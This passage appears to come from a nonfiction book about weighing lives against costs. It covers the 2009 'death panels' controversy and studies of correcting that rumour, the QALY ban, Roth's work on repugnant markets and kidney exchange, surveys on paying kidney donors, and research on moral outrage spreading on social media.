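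A published price on life is easy to attack, but it also helps outsiders argue. Joseph Goffman, who led the EPA's air office under Biden, says in Bloomberg Law's *Move to Mute Air Rule Health Costs Eases Deregulation* that cost-benefit analysis had helped the public understand the value of the agency's actions. An agency still makes the tradeoff without the analysis. If it rejects a $10 billion rule whose only benefit would have been to prevent 1,000 deaths, it has decided that preventing a death is not worth $10 million. The public can work this out only if the agency publishes the number of deaths the rule would have prevented.

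## Death panels: the 2009 fight over end-of-life counselling

The EPA had put a lower value on older people's lives, though only in an alternative estimate. Six years later, opponents of President Obama's health care reform accused the government of ranking lives by their worth. Many of them pointed to a clause that would have paid doctors to talk to patients about how they wanted to be treated near the end of life, and that involved no such ranking.

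### What the clause did

House Democrats introduced their health care bill on July 14, 2009. Section 1233 concerned Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. KFF Health News' *What The House Health Bill Says About End-Of-Life Care* explains that a 1990 law already required health care providers to keep written policies on advance directives, the documents in which people set out their wishes in case they become too ill to speak. But Medicare did not explicitly pay doctors to discuss them. The bill would have Medicare pay for one voluntary consultation every five years, which patients could use to ask for aggressive treatment as well as to decline it.

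The idea had not been controversial. Johnny Isakson, a Republican senator, had helped draft the end-of-life provisions, and Congress had passed a similar measure the year before.

*PolitiFact's Lie of the Year* (Holan, 2009) traces how the counselling provision became controversial. On July 16 Betsy McCaughey, a former lieutenant governor of New York, told a radio audience that the health care bill would force people on Medicare into sessions on "how to end their life sooner". A week later John Boehner, the Republican leader in the House, warned of "government-encouraged euthanasia". On August 7 Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president in 2008, wrote on Facebook that her parents or her baby with Down syndrome would have to stand before a "death panel" of bureaucrats, who would judge from their "level of productivity in society" whether they deserved care. She called such a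 system "downright evil".

None of the bills in Congress contained such a panel.

### A false claim and a prediction about rationing

The phrase "death panels" was a claim about what the bill said, which anyone could check by reading it. It was also a prediction that a government trying to save money would end up weighing lives against its budget, and the text of the bill can't prove or disprove that.

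An essay from the libertarian Cato Institute argues that Palin meant only the prediction. It points out that a talk between one doctor and one patient involves no panel. In the same post, Palin also wrote that government health care would "simply refuse to pay the cost", and that the sick, the elderly and the disabled would suffer most. The essay names a body that might refuse payment, the Independent Payment Advisory Board in the Senate bill, whose cuts to Medicare payments Congress could reverse only with difficulty.

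This reading is fair to part of the post but too generous to Palin overall. In November 2009 she told *National Review* that "while reading that section of the bill" it had become evident to her that a panel would decide who was worthy of care. In the same interview she said the term "should not be taken literally" and compared it to Reagan calling the Soviet Union the "evil empire". Switching between the literal and figurative meanings lets a speaker answer a factual challenge by saying she was warning about rationing, while listeners still picture a baby in front of a tribunal.

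The prediction had some basis, because the reform was supposed to control costs and care near the end of life is expensive. American Medical News (2009) reported the objection that the consultations were part of a bill whose stated purpose was to slow the growth of health spending. A patient might reasonably wonder whether a doctor paid by that programme would steer the conversation toward cheaper choices. Safeguards, such as rules on what the doctor must offer, could have answered this worry. The payment board never ruled on anyone's care, and Congress abolished it in 2018, before it had any members.

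Democrats mostly disputed whether the claim was true. Obama told Congress in September that it was "a lie, plain and simple". Drew Westen, a psychologist who advised Democrats, told Holan that they should have asked what fear the charge appealed to, then replied that insurance companies already ran death panels. That reply would have countered one taboo framing with another, and it would have conceded that somebody decides which treatments are worth paying for.

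### How many people believed it

Pew Research Center's *Health Care Reform Closely Followed, Much Discussed* reports a poll of 1,003 adults taken a week after Palin's post. Eighty-six percent had heard of death panels. Of those, 30 percent thought the claim was true, 50 percent thought it was false, and 20 percent didn't know, so about a quarter of all adults believed it. The figure was 47 percent among Republicans and 20 percent among Democrats. Older people, whom the claim was meant to frighten, were no more likely to believe it than anyone else.

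Belief in death panels persisted after the law passed in March 2010. In polls by the Kaiser Family Foundation, 40 percent of Americans in December 2010 and 36 percent in March 2012 thought the law let a government panel make decisions about end-of-life care for people on Medicare. This wording is milder than Palin's and may have attracted people who had only a vague idea of a committee. A later Public Policy Polling survey, reported by HuffPost, put belief at 29 percent.

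Silence from journalists can't explain this. *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky 2015) examined the 52 evening news stories that mentioned death panels on five television networks between 2009 and 2012. Only 7 percent repeated the rumour without any correction. A journalist corrected it in 43 percent of the stories, a Democrat in 30 percent and a Republican in 10 percent.

### Testing corrections

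Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013), in *The Hazards of Correcting Myths about Health Care Reform*, tested whether correcting Palin's claim helps. In March 2011 they showed 948 members of an internet panel a mock news article about it. For half of them, the article ended with a paragraph saying that non-partisan experts had found her wrong and describing what the House bill would really have paid for. Participants had already rated their feelings toward Palin from 0 to 100. They also took a five-question politics quiz, with questions such as how long a senator's term lasts.

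The correction worked for people who knew little about politics, including those who liked Palin, and for knowledgeable people who disliked her. But among people who answered four questions correctly and rated Palin at 79 or higher, those who read the correction were more likely to believe in death panels. At ratings of 89 or higher, they also opposed the law more strongly.

Nyhan and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable Palin supporters are better equipped to resist unwelcome information. This group must have been small, though, since only 19 percent of participants got four or more answers right and the average rating of Palin was 35. The estimates for the group come from a statistical model fitted to the whole sample, so they depend on the model's assumptions about how knowledge and liking for Palin combine.

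Berinsky studied who should deliver the correction. In May 2010 he assigned 1,701 American adults to read one of four articles about the reform, or no article. He then asked them whether the reform required elderly patients to meet government officials to discuss options including euthanasia. Every version with a correction quoted the American Medical Association and AARP, the large organization for older Americans. One version added a rebuttal by Isakson, and another added one by Earl Blumenauer, the Democratic congressman who had promoted the clause. A week later he recontacted people who had passed two attention checks.

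| Percent who rejected the rumour | Everyone, at once | Careful readers, at once | The same careful readers, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| No article | 50 | 58 | 57 |
| Rumour only | 45 | 43 | 43 |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 57 | 58 | 51 |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58 | 68 | 58 |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54 | 61 | 53 |

Berinsky concludes that the most convincing person to refute a rumour is a politician speaking against his own side's interest. This is plausible, and the Republican's rebuttal did best among careful readers of both parties. But its advantage over the other corrections was not statistically significant, and it almost vanished in the full sample. A week later, people who had read the rumour with his rebuttal were no more likely to reject the rumour than people who had read nothing.

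Support for the law did not depend only on whether people believed the rumour. Among careful readers, support was 51 percent for those given no article and 42 percent for those given the rumour alone. It was 48 percent when the Republican rebutted the rumour and 37 percent when the Democrat did. People who learn from an advocate that a charge is false may still keep thinking about the subject it raised.

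A second experiment, with 1,000 people in October 2010, tested whether repetition strengthens a rumour. Some participants answered memory questions that quoted it, such as who had warned about pulling the plug on Grandma. Among people who had read the rumour without a correction, these questions lowered the share who rejected it from 54 to 42 percent, a result at the edge of significance. Among those who had also read a correction, the share fell only from 62 to 58 percent, which could easily be chance. Repeating the rumour in order to refute it did no visible harm at the time. Of the people who read it with the correction, 60 percent rejected it, compared with 54 percent of those who read only the correct information. This is some reassurance for debaters who have to name an accusation before answering it.

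### Do corrections backfire?

The idea that correcting people entrenches their errors came mainly from a 2010 article by Nyhan and Reifler, in which corrections backfired in two of five experiments. Journalists and scholars gave the idea a lot of attention, but Nyhan (2021), in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, says that others stretched the finding well beyond the evidence. Other researchers later ran a large series of experiments and found no backfire. Nyhan now thinks such effects are extremely rare and that corrections usually make beliefs somewhat more accurate.

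But the improvement often doesn't last, and few people who see a false claim also see the correction. Before the 2016 election, only 3 percent of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Politicians also keep repeating the claim to their own supporters. Nyhan therefore puts more hope in discouraging politicians and the media from spreading false claims than in correcting the public afterwards.

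His revision fits Berinsky's results better than it fits the 2013 experiment. It also changes the advice for someone facing a false and outrageous accusation, who should answer it and expect to have to answer it again.

### What the phrase changed

By mid-August 2009 Charles Grassley, the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, was saying that the Senate would drop the counselling provision because people could misinterpret it, according to a newspaper report reproduced by the advocacy group Media Matters. Grassley himself had told a town hall meeting that people had "every right to fear". The House kept the provision, as Pallimed's *Advance Care Planning Provision Still Alive in Reform* (2009) noted in November, but the final law left it out.

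The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) then tried to do the same by regulation. From January 1, 2011, doctors could discuss end-of-life wishes as part of a patient's paid annual check-up. *Medicare about-face on end-of-life planning pay* (Silva and Glendinning, 2011) reported that the White House announced the item's removal on January 5. CMS's *Medicare Program; Amendment to Payment Policies Under the Physician Fee Schedule* (2011) explains that the agency had not had a chance to consider the "wide range of views" on the subject. This was partly true, because CMS had added the item only after the public comment period on its proposal, but the agency waived public comment again to remove it. House Republicans were to begin trying to repeal the whole law a week after the announcement.

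CMS agreed in 2015 to pay for end-of-life counselling, and doctors could bill for it from January 2016. The phrase "death panels" had probably delayed paid consultations by about five years, although nobody can know how quickly the clause would have passed without it.

The phrase's effect on the larger fight over the reform is harder to see. Opinion on the reform was already sharply divided by party, and Holan found it unclear whether Palin had swayed anyone undecided. Democrats even found the phrase useful, and nearly all of its roughly 40 appearances in the Congressional Record by December 2009 came from Democrats citing it as proof of Republican intransigence. They could drop Section 1233 with little loss and remove an embarrassment, but giving up the reform would have meant losing the main item on their agenda. Taboo framing may do the most damage to small measures like this one, which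 have many mild supporters but nobody willing to risk much for them.

### The ban on quality-adjusted life years

The law that lost the counselling clause also contained a rule against a real method of weighing lives against budgets, which uses the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A QALY combines how long people live with how well. A year in full health counts as 1, death as 0, and a year with an illness or disability as something in between, usually based on surveys of how bad people think the condition is. Analysts divide a treatment's extra cost by the QALYs it adds, and Britain's health service openly uses the result when deciding which drugs to buy.

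The Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbade Medicare to use cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding what to cover or how much to pay, and put a similar restriction on the research institute it created to compare treatments. Disability groups had objected to this kind of measure long before Palin's post. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to rank treatments for its poorest residents, saying the rankings discriminated against disabled people.

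Their argument is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose that a treatment costs $800,000 and adds ten years of life, and that an insurer pays up to $100,000 per QALY. For people otherwise in full health:

$800,000 ÷ (10 × 1.0) = $80,000 per QALY

For people with a paralysis that surveys rate at 0.6:

$800,000 ÷ (10 × 0.6) = about $133,000 per QALY

The insurer pays for the first group and refuses the second, although both would gain the same ten years. Disability groups add that the ratings often come from healthy people, who tend to imagine a condition as worse than people living with it find it. This objection doesn't depend on a taboo against pricing lives, and it would stand even if everyone agreed that health budgets need limits.

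Economists who defend the measure reply that someone always sets the limits. An insurer or government that can't compare treatments openly still refuses some, through high charges to patients, narrow rules on who qualifies, or low payments that drive doctors away. The philosopher Peter Singer made this case in July 2009, weeks before Palin's post. The Cato essay rejects his conclusion but agrees that Medicare and Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes, already ration in these ways. It objects that Singer has no right to an opinion on what six more months of someone's life are worth unless he is paying the bills. That is a good answer for people who buy their own treatment, but taxpayers pay much of Medicare's bill.

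Congress extended the principle in 2022, when it let Medicare negotiate drug prices but prohibited it from using research in ways that treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less. A 2024 federal rule barred health programmes that receive federal money from limiting care by valuing a longer life less because of disability. The House passed a wider ban on QALYs that year, but the Senate did not take it up.

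These rules allow a compromise, which is to count every added year of life equally, whatever the patient's condition, and still compare costs. In the example, the treatment would then cost $80,000 per added year for both groups. This method does not count it as a benefit when a drug makes those added years less painful, but it removes the discrimination that disability groups object to and still gives the public a figure to debate.

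## Paying kidney donors: repugnance as a limit on markets

The dispute over QALYs was about how much a health system should pay for a treatment, but American law forbids paying for a human kidney at all. The National Organ Transplant Act of 1984 makes it a crime to acquire or transfer an organ for "valuable consideration", although donors may recover expenses such as travel.

Healthy people can stay healthy with one kidney, so living people can donate, but there are far too few donors. *Paying for Kidneys* (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2019) reports that about 95,000 Americans were waiting for a kidney, that the average wait was around four and a half years on dialysis, and that several thousand people died each year because they could not find a donor. Black markets show that some patients would pay for a kidney and some people would sell one, but every country except Iran forbids the trade.

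### Transactions that other people forbid

The economist Alvin Roth, who designs markets, argues in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) that third parties' objections limit markets as firmly as technology does. In 1998, for example, Californians voted 60 to 40 to ban the sale of horse meat for people to eat. The voters objected to other people eating horses, not to killing horses in general. Owners may still kill a horse if they have no reason to know that anyone will eat it, and shops can apparently still sell the meat as pet food.

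Some transactions have become repugnant over time and others have stopped being so. Many Europeans once paid for their passage to America through indentured servitude, which is now illegal in the United States. Lending at interest was once repugnant and is now accepted, except under the usual reading of Islamic law. Life insurance met resistance at first because people felt it was indecent to price a life and bet on the date of death. In 1824 the medical journal *The Lancet* complained that anatomy schools depended on "resurrection men", who supplied corpses illegally, because the law let surgeons dissect only executed murderers. It blamed this rule for keeping alive the public prejudice against dissection. Parliament widened the legal supply of corpses in 1832, and museums now show partly dissected bodies to large audiences.

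It is hard to predict which transactions people will reject. In 1990 Congress let companies trade rights to pollute, with little public controversy. A year later, a World Bank memo signed by the bank's chief economist, Lawrence Summers, suggested that putting polluting industries in low-income countries would be efficient, and it drew a furious reaction. Both ideas move pollution to wherever it is cheapest to have it, but the memo was explicit that the poor would get it, which people could reasonably object to.

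In 2003 the US government dropped a plan for a market in which people could bet on terrorism-related events. The Senate minority leader, Tom Daschle, said he couldn't believe anyone would seriously propose "that we trade in death", and Senator Barbara Boxer said those responsible should lose their jobs. The practical objection that terrorists could place bets themselves might have been enough to defeat the plan, but the senators' remarks turned the debate to the officials' character.

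Roth uses dwarf tossing, in which a large person pays to throw a small one, often in a bar, as a case that involves little except repugnance. After several French towns banned it, a man who had made his living by being thrown sued. He won at first, but France's highest administrative court upheld the bans in 1995 because the practice affronted human dignity. He then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no work for dwarfs in France and that dignity consists in having a job. The committee sided with France. In his view, bans meant to protect his dignity had taken away what it depended on, and people who want to sell a kidney could make the same complaint.

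Roth also thinks people with a financial interest sometimes use repugnance to recruit allies. Some investors buy life insurance policies from dying people, who get cash while they can still use it. Insurance companies lobby against this, and opponents often point out that the investors profit from deaths. But companies that sell annuities, which pay out for as long as the customer lives, also profit when a customer dies early.

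### Exchanging kidneys without money

Many patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney, but their body would reject it. Suppose Ann has blood type A and her husband Ben, who wants to donate, has type B. Carl has type B, and his willing sister Dana has type A. Neither donor can help their own relative, but surgeons can give Ben's kidney to Carl and Dana's to Ann. Each donor then gives up a kidney so that someone they love can get one, and nobody pays.

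Surgeons had already arranged a few such exchanges when Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver helped set up programmes to find matches in New England and elsewhere. A match is more likely when more pairs are in the pool. In 2007 the local and regional programmes were arranging dozens of transplants, and Roth estimated that a national one might add several thousand a year.

Doctors regard kidney exchange and payment for kidneys differently. In 2006, one issue of the *American Journal of Transplantation* included Roth and colleagues' report on a new form of exchange, which drew no objections. The issue also included a proposal to give every living donor insurance, reimbursement for lost wages and a fixed sum, perhaps $5,000, for pain and suffering. An accompanying editorial attacked the payment proposal on moral grounds.

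One could argue that Ben receives valuable consideration, since his wife gets a kidney because he gave one. In early 2007 both houses of Congress passed bills amending the 1984 law to explicitly endorse exchange. In Fiske's terms for relationships, the two families are practising equality matching, as when people return a dinner invitation, rather than market pricing. A rich patient has no advantage over a poor one.

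A trade can be unacceptable even when no money changes hands. Roth and his colleagues also worked on Boston's system for assigning children to public schools, which gave children priority at a school an older sibling attended. Under one of their two proposals, two children could in effect have swapped priorities if each preferred the other's school. Both would have gained, but the proposal failed because people thought that the priorities existed to keep siblings together and that families shouldn't trade them. Kidney exchange, by contrast, achieves the donor's purpose of saving a relative.

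Kidney exchange directly helps only patients who already have a willing donor. Patients without one still have to wait for a kidney from a deceased donor or a living stranger.

### Removing people's objections one at a time

Payment might produce kidneys for these patients too, if the public would accept it under careful rules. Tetlock's *Coping With Trade-Offs* (2000), a chapter in *Elements of Reason*, tested whether people oppose such markets because of beliefs about consequences or out of simple aversion. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary on his blog, Bet On It, about 90 percent of the people surveyed opposed markets in organs and in babies for adoption. Their main reasons were that the rich would get the organs and babies, that desperation would drive the poor to sell, and that the problem might be solved without a market.

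Even when asked to imagine vouchers for the poor, a high guaranteed income for everyone and no working alternative, 60 percent were still opposed. So changes of this kind could meet the objections of about a third of the original opponents. The other two-thirds had objections that the changes could not meet, or did not believe in the changes. Someone asked to imagine a guaranteed income may still picture a seller who can't pay the rent. Caplan, who favours both markets, gives one figure for organs and babies together and no sample size. Opposition to selling babies may well have been stronger, since a baby can't agree to the sale.

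Larger surveys that asked only about organs found much less resistance. In *Sacred Values*, Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2015) surveyed 3,417 US residents and found that 52 percent supported payments for organs. Support was 71 percent among people who had read about the possible benefits of a regulated payment system. That 19-point increase is large for a short text, but the text described the possible benefits, and voters in a real campaign would also hear from opponents.

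In a 2019 study, the same economists asked which features of a payment system people object to, and whether extra transplants would change their minds. In late 2017 they surveyed 2,666 Americans who matched the adult population in age, sex, race and education. Everyone read a description of kidney failure, donation and the shortage, then considered one of eight ways to pay donors. The payment was $30,000 or $100,000, in cash or as a benefit such as tax credits, tuition vouchers or retirement savings. It came from either the patient or a public agency, which would allocate kidneys by medical priority.

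People then chose between this system and the current one five times. The first time, they assumed that payment would not raise the number of kidney transplants above the current 19,000 or so a year, about half of what patients need. The assumed number then rose in steps to 38,000, which would meet the whole need.

| Percent who supported paying donors | No extra transplants | Every patient's need met |
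|---|---|---|
| A public agency pays | 64 | 77 |
| The patient pays | 49 | 63 |

Support for paying kidney donors depended more on who paid than on how many patients got a kidney. Even if payment by patients would end the shortage, it had slightly less support than payment by an agency that would produce no additional kidneys. Neither the size of the payment nor the choice between cash and other benefits significantly affected support. People who objected to patients paying mainly worried that the kidneys would go to those who could afford them.

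Elias and colleagues describe each person's choice with a simple formula:

U = Π + ϱQ

Here Q is the number of extra transplants, ϱ is how much a person values each one, and Π is how much they like or dislike the payment system itself. They support the system if U is positive. Suppose someone's Π is −20 and she values every thousand extra transplants at +2. She would oppose a system that added 5,000 transplants (−20 + 10 = −10) and support one that added 15,000 (−20 + 30 = +10). If her Π were −50, she would need more than 25,000 extra transplants to support the system. The shortage is only about 19,000, so she would oppose the system even if it ended the shortage.

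About 18 percent of the participants behaved like the woman with a score of −20, opposing payment at first but accepting it once it produced enough kidneys. Another 46 percent favoured payment at every level, and 21 percent opposed it at every level. A further 4.5 percent supported payment only while the gains were small, and 11 percent fitted none of these patterns. Some of the 21 percent presumably hold a sacred value that no number of transplants could outweigh, while others may be like the woman with a score of −50. The survey results don't show who belongs to which group, because the largest benefit offered was an end to the shortage.

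To see whether people would back their opinions with money, the researchers offered participants an extra dollar if they let them donate a dollar to a foundation that wants to allow more kinds of payment to donors. Only 21.4 percent of the people who always opposed payment agreed, compared with 42.9 percent of everyone else. Since more than half of the others also refused, people must have had reasons besides opposing payment, such as doubt about a foundation they had never heard of.

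Half of the participants also rated the current system and the proposed one on six moral questions, such as whether the system exploited donors or violated human dignity, before making their choices. These ratings predicted support far better than age, income and the features of the system did, but answering the questions made no clear difference to how many people supported payment. Calm questions about fairness and dignity did not inflame people here, although Elias and colleagues point out that an emotional appeal might.

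### Whether repugnance is a reason

The bioethicist Leon Kass has argued that repugnance can carry wisdom, so people may be right to recoil from something before they can explain why. Most people now feel this way about slavery, and they don't need an argument to trust the feeling. Roth offers a test that helps Kass's case. Most arguments for letting a well-informed adult sell a kidney would, in principle, also justify letting him sell an eye, an arm or his heart. Many people who can accept kidney sales would reject heart sales immediately and only then look for the reason.

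There is a good reason to object to the sale of a heart, since the seller would die. The sale of an eye is harder to judge, because the seller would live and a blind person might see. But people were once just as certain that it was wrong to lend at interest or dissect the dead. Repugnance has been a good guide in some cases and a bad one in others, so it is a reason to look for what is wrong with a transaction, but it cannot settle the matter alone. Radcliffe-Richards and colleagues (1998), whom Roth quotes, suggest that the usual arguments against kidney sales are so weak that they must be attempts to justify the feeling, and that the repugnance of the rich and healthy can't justify taking away "the only hope of the destitute and dying".

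The philosopher Debra Satz and other writers object to exploitation, in which need makes someone accept a bargain he would otherwise refuse. The 2006 editorial against paying donors made a similar point, that a sum a chief executive would ignore could be several months' pay for a minimum-wage worker. Defenders of payment reply that poorer people already take dangerous and unpleasant jobs for money, and few of us think they lose their humanity by doing so.

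Worry about exploitation can lead to lower pay for poor people. In 2001 a US bioethics commission wrote that a review board may require researchers to pay subjects less when those subjects are likely to be poor. This protects them from temptation, but they then run the same risk for less money. A ban on paying kidney donors doesn't remove the pressure to donate, since a patient's relatives may feel that they have no choice. Two doctors who described Iran's system of paying donors reported that it had made this pressure less common.

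The Jerusalem rabbi Shlomo Zalman Auerbach held that selling a kidney is a good deed if the seller means to save a life, even if he would never have donated it unpaid. But he added that the community should search its soul for letting anyone become so desperate. On this view, something is badly wrong when a man sells a kidney to pay his debts, but forbidding the sale would not relieve them.

Michael Sandel argues that buying and selling some good things corrupts them, meaning that they lose part of their worth. Pope John Paul II, who praised organ donation as an act that builds a "culture of life", told transplant surgeons in 2000 that trading organs uses the body as an object and so violates human dignity. This objection would remain even if every seller were rich and well informed. It resembles Raz's claim that accepting money for a friendship ends it, and it has a similar weakness, because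 a patient who comes off dialysis is just as cured if the donor was paid. The sale may still damage the meaning of the act and other people's willingness to give freely.

The main reply to these objections is that people die because of the ban. This replaces a choice between a human body and money, which most people find taboo, with a choice between two things they hold sacred, protecting sellers from harm and saving patients who would die without a transplant. Kahn and Delmonico, who oppose sales, accept this comparison and answer that a market would only move the tragedy from the people waiting for organs to the people exploited into selling them. This is a better argument than simple refusal because it allows the two harms to be compared. Healthy donors usually recover, while some patients die waiting, so on a plain count of lives the case for some form of payment seems strong to me if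 it would increase the supply.

Roth thinks both sides avoid the other's best point. Opponents of sales rarely discuss the costs that the shortage imposes on patients, and many decline to discuss tradeoffs at all. Economists tend to reply as if a clear account of the gains from trade would end the argument, and seldom admit that even the best regulations would not prevent every abuse. He quotes a colleague who observed that almost everyone feels repugnance in the first ten seconds after hearing of a market in organs. After careful thought, some come to favour a market, while others remain opposed for deeper reasons.

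### What better rules could change

Several of these objections concern particular ways of paying donors, and governments could choose other ways.

| Objection | A rule that would help | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rich patients would get the kidneys | A public agency is the only buyer and allocates kidneys by medical need | Very little |
| People would sell because they need cash at once | Donors receive tax credits, tuition or retirement savings | Sellers would probably still be poorer than average |
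| Sellers would have poor medical care | The law sets standards for their health and aftercare | Some clinics would break the rules |
| Rich countries would import kidneys from poor ones | The law bans international trade | A black market, as there is now |
| Lenders would demand kidneys as security for debts | The law forbids such contracts | A later legislature could allow them |
| Selling treats the body as an object | None | The whole objection |

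Critics can attack a payment of any size. They can call a small payment exploitation, because the donor gets little for a kidney worth a great deal to the patient, and a large one undue influence, because it may persuade someone who would otherwise refuse. Participants in the 2019 survey were apparently less worried about size, since they supported a $100,000 payment about as much as a $30,000 one.

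Another objection is that payment would crowd out unpaid donation. Relatives might wait for a paid stranger to come forward, and families might become less willing to donate a dead relative's organs, including hearts and livers. If this happened on a large enough scale, payment would lead to more deaths. Arguing about dignity can't settle whether this would happen, and the answer may depend on the amount and form of the payment.

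### American proposals

Most proposals in the United States have tried to avoid an open market. Some would pay donors a modest fixed sum, and others would make the government the only buyer. The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued for a right of medical self-defence that would let a dying patient buy a kidney. Surgeons seem less hostile to payment than they once were. In an informal poll after a debate at a meeting of the American Society of Transplant Surgeons, most respondents were willing to consider a trial of payment.

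In 2022 a bill in Congress by Cartwright and Wilson would have authorized government-run pilot studies. The Cato Institute supported the bill, arguing that people's opinions respond to evidence, and that without evidence ideology takes over and compromise becomes very difficult. The New York state legislature was debating two bills to remove the financial disincentives that living donors face, a narrower aim than paying people to donate.

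A pilot study would show how many people come forward, who they are, how they fare afterwards and whether unpaid donations fall. The results could settle the question for the roughly 18 percent whose view depends on the number of transplants, though probably not for the 21 percent who opposed payment even when it would end the shortage. But paying even a few donors in a trial would break the 1984 law, so Congress would have to make an exception first.

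## Outrage on social media: why it spreads

Much public argument about questions like kidney sales now takes place on social media, where readers can reward a post by liking or sharing it without first hearing the other side. The author can see at once how many people approved. Psychologists have studied whether this favours outrage, mostly on Twitter (now X), where they could collect hundreds of thousands of public posts.

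### Counting moral and emotional words

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They used two existing word lists, one moral and one emotional. "Duty" was only on the moral list, "fear" only on the emotional list, and "hate" on both. They called the 159 words on both lists "moral-emotional". They then estimated how the number of retweets changed with each kind of word, allowing for factors such as the author's follower count and whether the tweet included a link.

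Each additional moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 19 percent more retweets for gun control, 17 percent for same-sex marriage and 24 percent for climate change. These effects multiply, so at the average of 20 percent, a tweet with three such words would get 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73 times as many retweets as a similar tweet with none. Purely moral words made no clear difference for gun control or same-sex marriage and added only 4 percent for climate change.

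One conservative tweet in the sample called gay marriage "a diabolical, evil lie aimed at destroying our nation", without giving a reason that an opponent could answer. But the list of moral-emotional words covers more than outrage, since it also includes positive words. In tweets about same-sex marriage, positive moral-emotional words nearly doubled sharing, and negative ones reduced it by 13 percent. Most people tweeting about the subject were in favour, and many of them used the hashtag #lovewins. In tweets about climate change, negative words increased sharing and positive ones had no clear effect. People seem to have shared whatever suited the mood of the discussion.

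Brady and colleagues also estimated each user's politics from the accounts they followed. For gun control, the effect of a moral-emotional word on sharing was about 20 percent stronger on the author's own side than on the other side, though this result was barely significant. The difference was 34 percent for climate change and unclear for same-sex marriage. Moral language therefore seems to rally an author's own side more than it reaches opponents, which makes it less useful to a debater facing a single judge, who may not be on either side.

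### The letters X, Y and Z

Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, doubted that data of this kind could support such conclusions. They reproduced Brady and colleagues' results from the original tweets, then applied the same word lists to tweets about six other events. For comparison, they tested a deliberately absurd theory, that having the letters X, Y and Z in a tweet makes people share it.

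| Subject | Tweets | Change in sharing per moral-emotional word | Change in sharing per X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | +15% | +8% |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | −9% | +13% |
| Mueller investigation | 39,068 | +28% | +12% |
| 2016 US election | 8,233 | No clear effect | +1% |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Women's March | 3,778 | No clear effect | −11% |

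Tweets with more moral-emotional words were shared more in two of the six sets, and tweets with more of the letters X, Y and Z were shared more in four. When Burton and colleagues controlled for followers, links and the other factors in the original study, the effect of moral-emotional words disappeared for COVID-19 but remained for the Mueller investigation. Tweet length might explain the result for X, Y and Z, since longer tweets contain more of every letter. But across many analyses of the three largest sets, some of which controlled for length, the typical effect of these letters was still positive.

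The letter X has no plausible effect on whether people share a tweet, so the comparison shows how easily a large, messy dataset can produce a statistically significant pattern without a causal link. It is weaker evidence that moral-emotional words have no effect. Three of the four datasets in which the effect did not appear were small, and the election dataset included only tweets already shared more than 1,000 times, so it couldn't be used to tell what separates popular tweets from ignored ones. The #MeToo result is harder to dismiss because that dataset was large. Burton and colleagues accept that the effect may exist and that laboratory work seems to support it.

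Word lists are also a crude way to find moral language. In an unfinished paper, *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) had a small language model judge the tweets instead. They report that moral content went with more sharing in seven of the nine sets of tweets from the two earlier studies, often with much larger effects than the word lists had found. For #MeToo, moral content went with nearly double the sharing. The gain over word lists looks exaggerated, because the word-list figures they use for the 2017 topics match the effects of purely moral words, which were always small. When the task was only to judge whether a tweet was moral, the model agreed with human readers 72 percent of the time, and the word lists 68 to 70 percent.

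The best estimate comes from Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), who combined the available studies in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* and found 13 percent more sharing for each moral-emotional word, with a likely range of 6 to 20 percent. An early version covered 27 studies from five laboratories and repeated the 2017 method on five newer disputes, including one over masks during the pandemic, according to Tech Policy Press' *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook, Twitter*. A summary shared by Van Bavel (2025), a co-author, puts the effect at 17 percent in larger studies whose researchers had committed to their analysis in advance.

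Combining many studies makes it unlikely that the link between moral words and sharing is a coincidence, but it can't show that the words cause the sharing. A shocking event may lead people both to use moral words and to share more. Brady and Van Bavel co-wrote both the combined analysis and the 2017 paper, so a similar analysis by their critics would be useful. I think the association is real and modest, and that it varies a good deal by topic.

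### Expression, reward and repetition

If readers reward outrage, social media users may learn to express more of it. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, used software trained to recognize outrage to study 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of the users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, during which he was accused of sexual assault. The other half, who were less political on average, had tweeted about United Airlines' forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked plane.

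Brady and colleagues estimated that when a user's outraged tweets got twice as many likes and shares as usual one day, that user expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day they tweeted. Someone who normally wrote 20 outraged tweets a day would write about half a tweet more. The estimate adjusts for how much the person tweeted and the response to their other tweets. The researchers argue that this small effect can add up over time and across a network. It may also be larger for politicians, whose likes and shares can much more than double.

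Other details fit the idea that people were learning. The effect was weaker among users who had been tweeting for longer and had presumably already adjusted to their audience. An unusually good response predicted more outrage, but an unusually poor one predicted less in only one of the two groups. Brady and colleagues suggest this is because platforms display likes prominently, whereas a missing like is easy to overlook. If so, this learning may increase outrage more readily than it reduces it.

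Users also seem to copy the people around them. Those whose contacts held more extreme political views expressed more outrage, even after the researchers allowed for the users' own views. Their behaviour depended less on likes, perhaps because they already knew what their network expected. But outraged people may also choose extreme contacts, and the Twitter data can't separate this from copying.

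Two experiments, each with 120 people, dealt with this problem by assigning each participant to an invented network. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from their network, of which either nine or none expressed outrage. Then, in each of 30 rounds, they chose to post either an outraged or a neutral political tweet, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

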